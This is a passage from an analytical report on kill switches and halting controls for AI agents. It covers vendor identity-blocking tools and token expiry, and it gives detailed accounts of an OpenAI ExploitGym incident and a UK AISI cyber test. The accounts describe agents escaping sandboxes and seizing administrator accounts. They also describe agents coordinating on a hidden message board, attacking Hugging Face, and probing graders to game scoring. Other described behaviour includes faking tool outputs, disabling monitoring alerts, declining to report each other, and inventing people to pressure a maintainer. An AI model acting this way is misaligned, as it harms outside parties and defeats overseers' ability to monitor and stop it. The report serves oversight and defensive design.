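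The same reasoning applies to operators' stop controls. A control channel on an ordinary local port, such as the one Hawk opens on an operator's computer, needs these checks more than the Unix socket that Inspect uses for stop commands, which web pages cannot normally open.

### Separate permissions for a public test server

A public test server has at least four kinds of user, and if they all share one key, most of them have too much access. The table shows a reasonable way to divide access among them.

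| Permission | Who needs it | What it allows | What it should not allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit work | Registered testers and their agents | Sending an attempt and receiving its result | Reading other people's attempts or changing the targets |
| Read results | Researchers checking scores | Reading scores and selected logs | Running code |
| Administer the server | A few of the owner's staff | Changing targets, keys and network rules | Access through the public submission address |
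| Stop the server | On-call staff and several colleagues | Refusing new work and ending active work | Starting work, reading logs or reopening the server |

Some products already divide access in this way. Securosys' *Configure API Keys* describes a service with one key for uploading code and another for running it. These keys protect only those two endpoints, and the company recommends signed tokens, which Hawk also uses for login, to customers who want to protect the rest. An older AI challenge platform described by Code Climate has separate keys for organisers and participants, and replacing a key immediately invalidates the old one.

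The submission key needs the tightest limits because an agent may hold it. An operator should assume that the agent can read any credential in its sandbox and pass it on. If each run has its own key that works for one task and expires when the run ends, a copied key is of little use afterwards.

Results need their own protection because a later agent that could read successful submissions could use them as answers and score well without solving the tasks. The agents downloaded a private CyberGym file from Hugging Face, which shows that they would go beyond public sources to get benchmark material.

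The administration and stop controls should run outside the machine that executes submissions, since code that gains root access there could disable or replace them. In a similar incident inside OpenAI's own test environment on 19 July, an agent replaced the programs that accepted connections to a CyberGym challenge container with its own, which gave it control of an endpoint that other agents were using. On a cloud service, the owner can put the stop control in the provider's account console, which submitted code cannot access unless someone has left credentials in the container.

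People outside the owner's organisation may also need the server stopped, as Hugging Face did. They need a published contact who can check their claim and act on it at any hour. They should not hold a stop credential themselves, because anyone could claim to be under attack. If the owner can't be found, the request must go to the hosting company, which can shut the application down without the owner's login.

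## Okta and MuleSoft: stopping an agent by blocking its identity

A company can't always end an agent's process quickly, since the agent may be running on an employee's laptop or on another company's servers. In 2026 several vendors sold a kill switch that makes other systems refuse the agent's requests while its process keeps running. Okta offers one as part of its login service, and MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, offers one with its software for connecting business systems. The security company CrowdStrike added its own in November.

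Okta and MuleSoft built these products for business agents, such as those that answer customers or write code for employees. Blocking an agent's identity is also relevant to evaluation platforms, because test agents use credentials to reach models and other services, and an operator may want to cut that access before ending a run.

### Disabling an agent in Okta

An administrator first registers the agent with Okta, which gives it a record much like an employee's account. According to Okta's *AI agents*, the agent proves its identity with a cryptographic key, and a linked application ties it to the people who use it. An authorization server issues the access tokens that the agent presents to other services, such as a code repository or a database.

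To use the kill switch, an administrator manually disables the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server. The agent then can't obtain new tokens. Nothing triggers the switch automatically, even if the agent breaks a rule or behaves strangely. Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up alerts in their security-monitoring software and to write a procedure for the staff who receive them. Okta plans to add automatic triggers.

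Okta warns that a change to an authorization server's token lifetime applies to every client of that server, so disabling the server would presumably stop all of its clients, including software other than the agent, from getting new tokens. A team could avoid this by using a separate authorization server for its agent tests. If only part of an agent's access is a problem, Okta also lets an administrator deactivate a single connection, such as the one to a particular database.

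Doing all this requires an Okta administrator account. Okta's instructions include no separate login for the switch, so the check is whatever the company requires when administrators sign in. The operator who notices a test agent misbehaving will often not be an Okta administrator and will have to find one.

### Quarantine at MuleSoft's model proxy

MuleSoft's switch works at the model proxy, the relay between an agent and the model it uses. Each request carries a signed token. The proxy verifies the token, reads the agent's identifier from it and refuses the request if that agent is quarantined.

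MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes how to quarantine an agent that the detection software has flagged. An operator logs in, opens the security page, reads the agent's history, chooses "Quarantine agent" and confirms. The audit log records who did it. MuleSoft lists five permissions for the feature as a whole, including the rights to create and edit the proxies' settings. A person who only needs to stop agents should not have to hold those rights. Hawk's control channel has a similar problem.

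According to MuleSoft's release announcement, an operator can stop a single request, a session, one agent or a whole tenant (a customer's entire account). Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* lists the same four options, but MuleSoft's setup instructions explain only how to quarantine an agent. Stopping a session would suit an agent that has gone wrong in one conversation. Stopping a tenant would also halt unrelated agents.

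Before the release, MuleSoft also said that staff could trigger the kill switch from Slack, Microsoft Teams, the ServiceNow help-desk software or an API. This helps an engineer who gets an alert on a Saturday afternoon, but it makes the switch's security depend partly on the engineer's chat account. The announcement does not explain how MuleSoft checks who sent a command from Slack. Perez's example of the impersonated owner shows that checking a display name would not be enough.

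### CrowdStrike's switch

SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s Falcon Guardian shrinks an AI agent’s blast radius* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's product chief, AJ Shipley, said in September 2026 that the company had no kill switch of the kind customers might expect. CrowdStrike launched one on 3 November, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*.

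CrowdStrike says an authorized administrator can stop an agent, keep it from restarting on chosen machines and cut off its access to the company network. Its press release doesn't explain how the administrator proves their identity. The company advertises its kill switch as ending an agent "where it runs", but the first version stops the agent at a gateway that the agent's traffic passes through. DQChannels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* described termination on the machine itself as the next planned step, so at launch the product also worked mainly by removing access.

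### Tokens that outlive the switch

An agent's access token is signed and carries an expiry time, like the login tokens on Hawk. A service can check the token locally by verifying the signature with Okta's public key and reading the expiry time. This is fast, but a revoked token still passes because revoking it doesn't change its contents. The service can instead check remotely, by querying Okta for whether the token is still active. Okta's *Validate Access Tokens* recommends this slower check for anyone who needs a guarantee that the token hasn't been revoked.

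Suppose an agent receives a 60-minute token at 9:00 and an administrator disables the agent at 9:10. The agent can't get another token, but its current one may work for another 50 minutes, enough for 300 requests at six a minute. If the administrator also revokes the token at 9:10, services that check tokens remotely will refuse it, but services that check locally will accept it until 10:00.

Many services avoid a remote check on every request because Okta limits how often they can run one. *Alternatives to remote validation of tokens*, a thread on Okta's developer forum, mainly suggests issuing tokens that last five minutes, the shortest lifetime Okta allows. The agent renews them with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the administrator must also revoke. In the example, a five-minute token issued at 9:09 would work for only four minutes after the switch. But a login outage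 would start to interrupt legitimate test runs within five minutes.

Okta's descriptions of its switch have differed on this point. Okta earlier advertised a feature that could instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens. But according to a June 2026 copy of its support instructions, existing tokens stay valid until they expire unless an administrator revokes them.

Okta has since closed part of this gap by adding Agent Gateway, a relay between agents and the tools they use. Once an administrator deactivates an agent, the gateway blocks its requests even if its token has not expired. Releasebot's *Okta Identity Engine Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists this "Runtime Kill Switch" in a preview release of 2 December 2026. A deactivated agent can still use its token on services it reaches without the gateway.

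MuleSoft's block doesn't depend on the expiry time either, because the model proxy checks the agent's identifier on each request. MuleSoft's pre-release announcement also says the switch instantly revokes the agent's tokens, but the setup instructions describe only the block at the proxy. An operator whose agents use the same tokens for a database or a code repository should therefore test whether those services also reject the tokens.

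CrowdStrike's press release does not mention tokens. Cutting a machine off from the company network would stop an agent on that machine from using a token on the network, but would not invalidate a copy of the token held elsewhere. The problem extends beyond these vendors. Microsoft's *Deactivate app registration* warns that after an administrator deactivates an application, its existing tokens remain valid for their full lifetime.

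### Why each agent needs its own identity

If 20 agents share one credential, an administrator can block all of them or none. The logs are also less useful because every action appears under the same name. OpenAI's test workloads shared a credential in July 2026. Official guidance on agents also covers their identities.

MuleSoft asks customers to register each agent under a unique name and ID. The login service must put that ID in the agent's token, along with the identity of the person the agent is working for. The detection software and the kill switch must both read the agent's ID from the same part of the token. Otherwise, the detection software may flag one identity while the kill switch blocks another. MuleSoft also lets an administrator enter a list of agents to block, but each entry must match the agent's ID exactly, so a typo can leave the agent running.

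On Hawk, a job can run with its creator's own access token, so blocking that identity would probably cut off the person and all their other jobs. To stop only one run, the platform would need to create an identity for each run and remove it when the run ends. That is a lot of administration for a test with hundreds of short runs, but software can do it.

Shipley applied the idea to the Hugging Face attack, which he said involved between 1,000 and 1,400 agents. He said CrowdStrike could give each agent a unique identifier to prevent them from using systems together without permission. The identifiers might have helped OpenAI tell the agents apart and limit what they could reach inside the company. They would have helped less outside the company, because the agents shared credentials they had found in public places, and the services that accepted those credentials would not have received the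 identifiers.

### What continues after the block

In the invented example of 200 runs, suppose each agent has its own identity and the operator quarantines the agent in run 27. The model proxy rejects that agent's next request, and the other 19 active agents keep running. If the harness keeps retrying, run 27 still occupies one of the 20 active places, so no queued run replaces it.

The background program in the sandbox also keeps running. It can search files or try to crack passwords on the machine without logging in to anything. MuleSoft says a single "Restore" command returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the stop. That may be true of the agent's access, but the background program could have changed files in the meantime, so an operator should inspect the sandbox before restoring the agent.

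An agent can also use credentials that the identity system didn't issue. In Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise*, a developer pastes a GitHub token and a Slack token into an agent's configuration file. Disabling the agent in Okta would not cancel either token, and the same was true of the Hugging Face tokens that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset in July. Such tokens can do serious damage if they are long-lived. In the summer of 2025, according to SC Media, attackers used long-lived tokens stolen from the Salesloft Drift service to break into hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems.

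Legitimately issued tokens can cause the same problem. SecureAuth's *The new JML gap* argues that an agent may store tokens from other services and keep renewing them after an administrator has revoked its access in Okta. SecureAuth competes with Okta, so it has a reason to stress this weakness, but its argument is consistent with Okta's account of how tokens work. Okta also notes that deleting an agent's record removes the agent from Okta but not from the product where it runs.

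Actions that the agent has already requested may also go ahead. If it has scheduled ten cloud machines to start at midnight, the cloud service can start them without further instructions from the agent. MuleSoft's announcement describes a "soft stop" that lets work in progress finish. This is sensible when a business agent is halfway through a customer's order, but an operator who has just seen an agent attack a third party's server should choose the hard stop, then search the logs for pending requests and cancel each one.

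MuleSoft says that stored instructions, automatic retries and other routes to a model have no effect after a quarantine. But according to its setup instructions, the block applies only at model proxies where an administrator has installed the kill-switch policy. An agent with a key to an outside model provider could avoid those proxies, and a stored instruction that needs no model could still run.

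### Knowing which agent to stop

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, thinks detecting a harmful agent is harder than stopping it. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Parnes compares a kill switch to a brake, which is useful, but the driver still has to know when to press it. A security team has to notice the harmful behaviour, identify the right agent in time and prove afterwards what it did.

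The vendors address this by selling detection along with the switch. MuleSoft's detector checks traffic at the model proxy for leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra privileges, and prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions). Customers can add their own rules. CrowdStrike says its software records what an agent is told to do, what it communicates and what it executes. IBTimes UK's *'You Stay in Control'* says that, alongside the launch, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler AI, which makes monitoring software, for a reported $400 million. Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describes an Okta feature that uses CrowdStrike's software to find unregistered agents.

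MuleSoft cites a survey of 306 corporate security chiefs in which fewer than half could identify every AI agent in their organisation. An evaluation platform can identify its agents more easily because it starts them itself and can keep a list.

Harmful behaviour is harder to recognise on an evaluation platform. In a hacking test, an agent is supposed to look for ways to gain extra privileges, so MuleSoft's built-in detector could raise alerts about agents that are doing what the testers asked. By default, the detector then waits an hour before sending another alert about the same agent, type of behaviour and verdict. If the agent attacks its assigned target and ten minutes later attacks a real company in the same way, the operator might not get a second alert. A custom rule about contact with anything outside the test would be more useful, though the detector would still check only what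 passes through the model proxy.

MuleSoft argues that it makes sense to stop an agent early, on suspicion, because an operator can restore it in seconds if the stop was a mistake. But MuleSoft does not quarantine an agent until a person has reviewed the alert, so the agent may keep running while that person is asleep. Some competitors automate the decision. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that Trust3 AI's product can stop an agent when the agent's security score falls below a set level.

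Human review before blocking is a reasonable default for a business, because a false alarm could cut off an agent that is serving customers. Testers usually lose much less from a false alarm, so they have a stronger case for blocking first and reviewing afterwards, at least for severe alerts.

MuleSoft says it keeps a hash-chained record of each stop, in which every entry contains a digest of the one before, so later tampering can be detected. The record is good evidence of who stopped the agent and when, but investigators would also need the harness logs and the contents of the sandbox to reconstruct what the agent did.

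### Use on evaluation platforms

No AI developer or government institute appears to have said publicly that it uses any of these kill switches on an evaluation platform. Hawk can use a service such as Okta to log in its human users, but that function is separate from the kill switches.

CrowdStrike runs its own tests of agents that carry out cyberattacks. Its *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes a relay that adds credentials to an agent's requests after they leave the sandbox, so the agent never holds the credentials. These are for tests only, staff can revoke them immediately, and every run has a time limit. The article does not mention the AI Kill Switch, though it may be older than that product. CrowdStrike has also agreed to buy Dreadnode, whose platform shuts down the sandboxes when an operator cancels an evaluation, so the company may soon own both kinds of control.

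Blocking an agent's identity leaves the sandbox and its files in place for investigators. A security team could also do it without access to the test platform, which would help on Hawk when a job's creator is asleep and nobody else has the right to stop the job. The team would still need someone to end the run afterwards, because programs would remain in the sandbox.

MuleSoft recommends practising stopping and restoring an agent that is not in real use. On an evaluation platform, operators could give a harmless agent its own identity, have it call every service that the test agents can reach, and then block it. Timing how long each service takes to refuse the agent would give them a better measure of how quickly a block works than the token's official lifetime. Any service that never refuses the agent needs a separate stop procedure.

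## OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation: a late stop and new halting rules

OpenAI had several chances to stop the evaluation before its agents got into Hugging Face. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. When it first disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally block high-risk hacking.

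The sandboxes had no direct internet access. The agents escaped through Artifactory, a package server that could reach the internet so that research workloads could install software. The server also held the agents' message board.

### The alert of 27 June

An internal team noticed the first signs in late May, while OpenAI was training new research models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the team saw an agent using the message board, as well as internet access that the company had not allowed.

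On 27 June a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also saw that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Scanning is normal in a hacking test, so the staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. But each agent was supposed to attack one assigned program, and Artifactory was not a target.

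The evening before, agents had also obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. Responders did not notice for almost nine days, during which the agents ran their own code on the server and shared what they learned. Late on 4 July, the volume of their activity made Artifactory unavailable.

### The repair and the restart

While recovering the server on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken it over. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and paused some evaluations. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect.

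OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, after responders had blocked the known flaw in a package server and reported it to the server's developer. Resuming was defensible if that flaw was the problem, but the agents were still looking for ways out and found another flaw. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached an outside website. By that afternoon they were leaving each other messages again. Some of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed, so erasing the board had not removed whatever the model had learned from using it.

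The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July and were running their own commands there by 16:07. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. On 17 July, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible, and it asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Many agents stopped during the attack, but apparently not because anyone at OpenAI had decided to end it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that a large share of the agents on the message board stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July. All eleven agents that its analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by then or soon afterwards. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation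 Redwood Research, suspect that some outside process killed the runs, but they don't know what it was. The remaining agents continued the attack.

### The stop on 19 July

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and at 17:37 began stopping active runs and disabling the evaluation throughout the research environment. By 20 July they had blocked new launches.

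The alert concerned Artifactory's accounts and did not identify which run was responsible, so responders presumably spent part of those five and a half hours finding the source. Meanwhile, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials, including some belonging to the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. Agents also took control of the machine hosting their container and created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the stop began, one agent solved its assigned challenge.

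| From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team sees the first signs, late May | Stop begins, 19 July, 17:37 | Nearly 8 weeks |
| Responders trace an alert to ExploitGym, 27 June | Stop begins | 22 days |
| Rebuilt server comes online, 6 July, 01:16 | Agents reach the internet, 8 July, 00:06 | 46 hours 50 minutes |
| Agents reach the internet | Agents first extract Hugging Face data, 11 July, 04:38 | 3 days 4½ hours |
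| Agents first extract Hugging Face data | Stop begins | 8 days 13 hours |
| Security tool raises an alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Stop begins | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Stop begins | OpenAI shuts down the last known copy of the models, 29 July | About 10 days |

Hugging Face ended the agents' access to its systems six days before OpenAI stopped the evaluation. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, which is how the companies realized they were investigating the same incident.

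### What remained after the stop

In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six pods (groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together) that agents had created. They also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had made. One account that an agent had created on the afternoon of 19 July lasted until 00:55, more than seven hours after the stop began.

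Such leftovers are dangerous because other agents can use them. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different research model from the one that had led the Hugging Face attack. They found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory. They used these to make themselves administrators again, which ending the earlier runs would not have prevented.

Agents also left scripts that would act after their own runs had finished. These scripts waited for the grading program to check the agent's work, then reported to the message board how the check was done. Wijk and colleagues counted 351 messages connected with the scripts.

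OpenAI initially denied the research sandboxes all outgoing network access. It blocked their access to Artifactory and later removed the server from that environment. It also began rebuilding the cluster that the agents had taken over, along with its database and storage.

Stopping the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the family of research models involved was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the models' weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model, which had been receiving little traffic. The sequence suggests that OpenAI had no complete list of where these models were running, and a stop command can only reach known workloads.

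Ending the evaluation on 27 June would have disrupted far less work than the wider pause that eventually followed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused every workload in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, then reviewed each one before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

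### Why the warnings did not lead to a stop

Different people at OpenAI held the information needed to stop the evaluation earlier. The team that noticed the message board in May knew that agents were communicating and reaching the internet. The people who responded on 27 June also knew about the board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the board or the significance of the agents' messages.

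The leaders did not know that agents had been passing each other ways around the company's controls for weeks, so they treated the 5 July incident as a compromised server and had it repaired. Had they known, they might have kept the evaluation off until they could prevent this. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. It also points out that such behaviour by agents does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security team may patch the flaw and leave the agents' conduct to researchers, who may not hear about it.

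OpenAI also did not run chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations, although it already used them on many training runs and most internal coding. These monitors examine the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. They were the kind most likely to detect the problem, because the agents often wrote openly that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The alerts of June and July came from a tool that monitors networks and accounts, which can detect a scan but not an agent's stated reason for it.

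The evaluation's limits also gave little protection. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some tasks are impossible because the specified flaw cannot produce the required attack. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning than its products allow, and agents that used more reasoning were more likely to join the board. Smaller budgets for the unsolved tasks would probably have ended many runs before the attack, with little effect on the measurement.

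Most of the agents involved already had the correct flag, worked out from public code. They kept going because they had read that a grader would also check how they obtained it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and received full marks. The platform had each flag in advance, so a halt condition could have ended a run when the flag first appeared in its transcript. This would have stopped many of these agents days before they reached Hugging Face, and a person could then have decided whether each solution was honest.

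### One credential for many workloads

Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential to install packages from Artifactory. Revoking it to block the misbehaving agents would therefore also have blocked ordinary training runs. OpenAI does not say whether this affected the advice of 27 June.

On 26 June, the agents also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into an administrator's credential.

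On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads but did not give each agent its own identity. The rebuilt server accepted some requests without a login, and agents used these to create the second message board. On 9 July, the server issued anonymous users access tokens valid for a year. Responders therefore could not keep one agent off the board by revoking a credential. They could end the agent's run, change its sandbox's network rules or close the server to everyone.

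Separate credentials for each run would have helped only if the server had required them. The agents might have shared these too, as they shared the credentials they found online. But the records would then have shown several sandboxes using one run's credential, which is a good reason for an automatic alert.

### About 1,200 agents, and no report to a person

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents from 7 July. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

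The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to what the others were doing. They found three to six, and none followed through. One agent reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board instead.

Operators therefore can't count on agents to report one another, even when the agents recognise that something is wrong. A tool for flagging problems to staff would at least remove the practical obstacle. In a related approach, OpenAI now rewards models during training for recognising a broken task and then asking for clarification or stopping safely.

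The agents developed stop commands for each other. An agent could post a "hold" or a "veto" to keep others from touching shared equipment or carrying out a plan. These commands sometimes worked. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead.

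The board did not check who had written a message, and on 13 July one agent accidentally gave an instruction under another's name. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could verify that a command came from the same agent as before. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

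Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and had more access than outsiders usually get, including to the agents' unedited reasoning. But OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore did not cover the stop on 19 July. It also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response. Almost all public information about the decisions of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July comes from OpenAI.

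The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free model use. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

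### The rules announced in August

Legislators introduced bills in response to the incident, and OpenAI changed its rules. Its monitoring system is now meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. The most severe alerts, such as those about an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

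On 27 June, the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the evaluation. Under the new rule, they would need proof that the alert was false before letting the evaluation continue. It would not be enough that agents in a hacking test often scan networks.

If staff meet both 30-minute targets, up to an hour can pass between the discovery of a problem and the pause. That is much shorter than the delay on 19 July, but an agent making six tool calls a minute could make 360 calls in that time. The rule also depends on people answering their pages. In August, OpenAI was building a system that would terminate evaluations automatically if nobody responded within a short period.

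OpenAI was also developing a tool to find and halt workloads across the company by type of workload, type of agent or evaluation task. With such a tool in July, responders could have selected ExploitGym to stop the evaluation, then selected the research model to stop its other workloads, instead of tracking them down over the following ten days. The tool would still need an accurate record of which model each workload uses.

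Finally, OpenAI said it would settle who makes the main decisions in such an incident, including whether to pause or end the activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The restart decision is as important as the others, because the agents attacked Hugging Face after OpenAI had paused the evaluations and then allowed them to resume.

### What was in force by late 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a monitoring system with four automated layers. Small classifiers scan a model's internal activity for worrying patterns, and a second model reviews whatever they flag. An investigating agent then reconstructs the case and can read the monitored agent's full history. For sensitive workloads, a final step compares the transcript with network records before the system decides whether to alert a person.

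NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier training runs and internal coding agents skip the first layer and go straight to the reviewing model, which checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI was still moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, so the existing gaps can presumably be longer. This weakens the 30-minute notification goal, because the 30 minutes start only when a check has found something.

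The table gives the latest known position on each rule.

| Rule | August 2026 | October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of evaluations | Required for tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | In force for every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra; covers most workloads of somewhat weaker models |
| Notification within 30 minutes | A goal | Regular checks every 30 minutes still to come |
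| Round-the-clock paging | In force for the most severe alerts | In force for the most severe alerts |
| Pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Expected of staff | No known change |
| Automatic termination if nobody responds | In development | Not known to be in use |
| Halting by workload, agent or evaluation type | In development | Not known to be in use |
| Assigned decision rights | In preparation | Safety review required before a model moves to the next stage; no public list of who may stop a run |

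The August and October descriptions of monitoring coverage differ. The model that led the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The August rule would cover all tool-using evaluations of such a model. But if OpenAI considers it less capable than Astra, the October description guarantees monitoring for only most of its workloads.

A real incident in September showed that the paging could work. During a training run, a model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened their containment. It is not publicly known how long the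 run continued after the alert.

OpenAI disclosed two cases in October that went less well. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened the monitoring of other workloads. In one case, an agent emptied the lists of people who receive alerts, so the monitor kept recording its findings but no longer sent alerts to anyone. OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and nothing stopped the runs automatically.

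A 30-minute deadline does not help if the alert never arrives. OpenAI has since instructed the model that reviews its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to automatically terminate any workload that lacks adequate monitoring. METR reported in October that outside testers had found gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents.

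By November, OpenAI was also relying more on prevention. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommends that developers train frontier models without live internet access. The company has its strongest models continuously try to break out of its sandboxes so that staff can find weaknesses first.

### Would the new monitoring have given a day's warning?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach if it had been running in July. The dates are consistent with this claim, since agents reached the internet more than three days before they extracted any of Hugging Face's data. In October, OpenAI reported replaying the recorded activity through its current monitors. In that replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

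It is unclear which escape OpenAI means. An alert 30 minutes after the internet access of 8 July would have come about 76 hours before the breach, which OpenAI would be unlikely to describe as "more than 30 hours". OpenAI may be counting from the night of 9 July, when an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox and then got onto the internet. In that case, the alert would have come almost two days after the first outside access, and too late for the owner of the open CyberGym server, where agents had begun running code that morning.

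The warning would still have given responders enough time to act before the Hugging Face breach. If the page had arrived exactly 30 hours before the breach, at 22:38 on 9 July, and responders had taken as long as they did on 19 July, they would have begun stopping the runs at about 04:12 on 10 July, a full day before agents reached Hugging Face's data. The new rule would have required a pause by 23:08 on 9 July.

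But this assumes that the staff would have acted when paged. On 27 June they had two weeks' warning and let the evaluation continue. The 30-minute rule may therefore have improved the chance of a timely stop as much as the better monitors did.

The replay is also an easier test than a new incident. During its investigation, OpenAI used what it learned to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, they should do well on the July transcripts. The September case is stronger evidence because the monitors caught an escape that OpenAI had not already studied, though that escape involved a single model using a simpler route.

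The transcripts themselves may also be unreliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked the output of their tools, so the transcript did not show what had really happened. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, since OpenAI had given them the transcripts. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments. A monitor could probably have noticed them, because the agents had to set them up in plain view and did not try to disguise their reasoning. Comparing transcripts with network records, as OpenAI now does for sensitive workloads, is a sensible defence against more careful fakes.

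No one outside OpenAI has published a check of the replay. Independent researchers could do one if the company let them run the monitors on the July transcripts and record when each alert appears.

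## UK AI Security Institute: runs stopped within an hour of an alert

AISI ended its test within an hour of an alert, much sooner than OpenAI did in the same month. But AISI's agents had already been acting against outsiders for about three days.

### The test and the 19 actions

The test compared a new cyber range with an older one. A cyber range is a simulated company network that an agent tries to break into step by step until it reaches a protected piece of data. AISI did 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Virtual machines kept the agents apart from AISI's other systems. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

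In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, all between 25 and 28 July 2026. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. Other agents planted malicious code in public repositories, shared a GitHub credential and opened accounts with internet services to support their attacks. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

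Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs (21%). Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurred in one of its 35 runs (3%). This is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is safer, because, as The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out, AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

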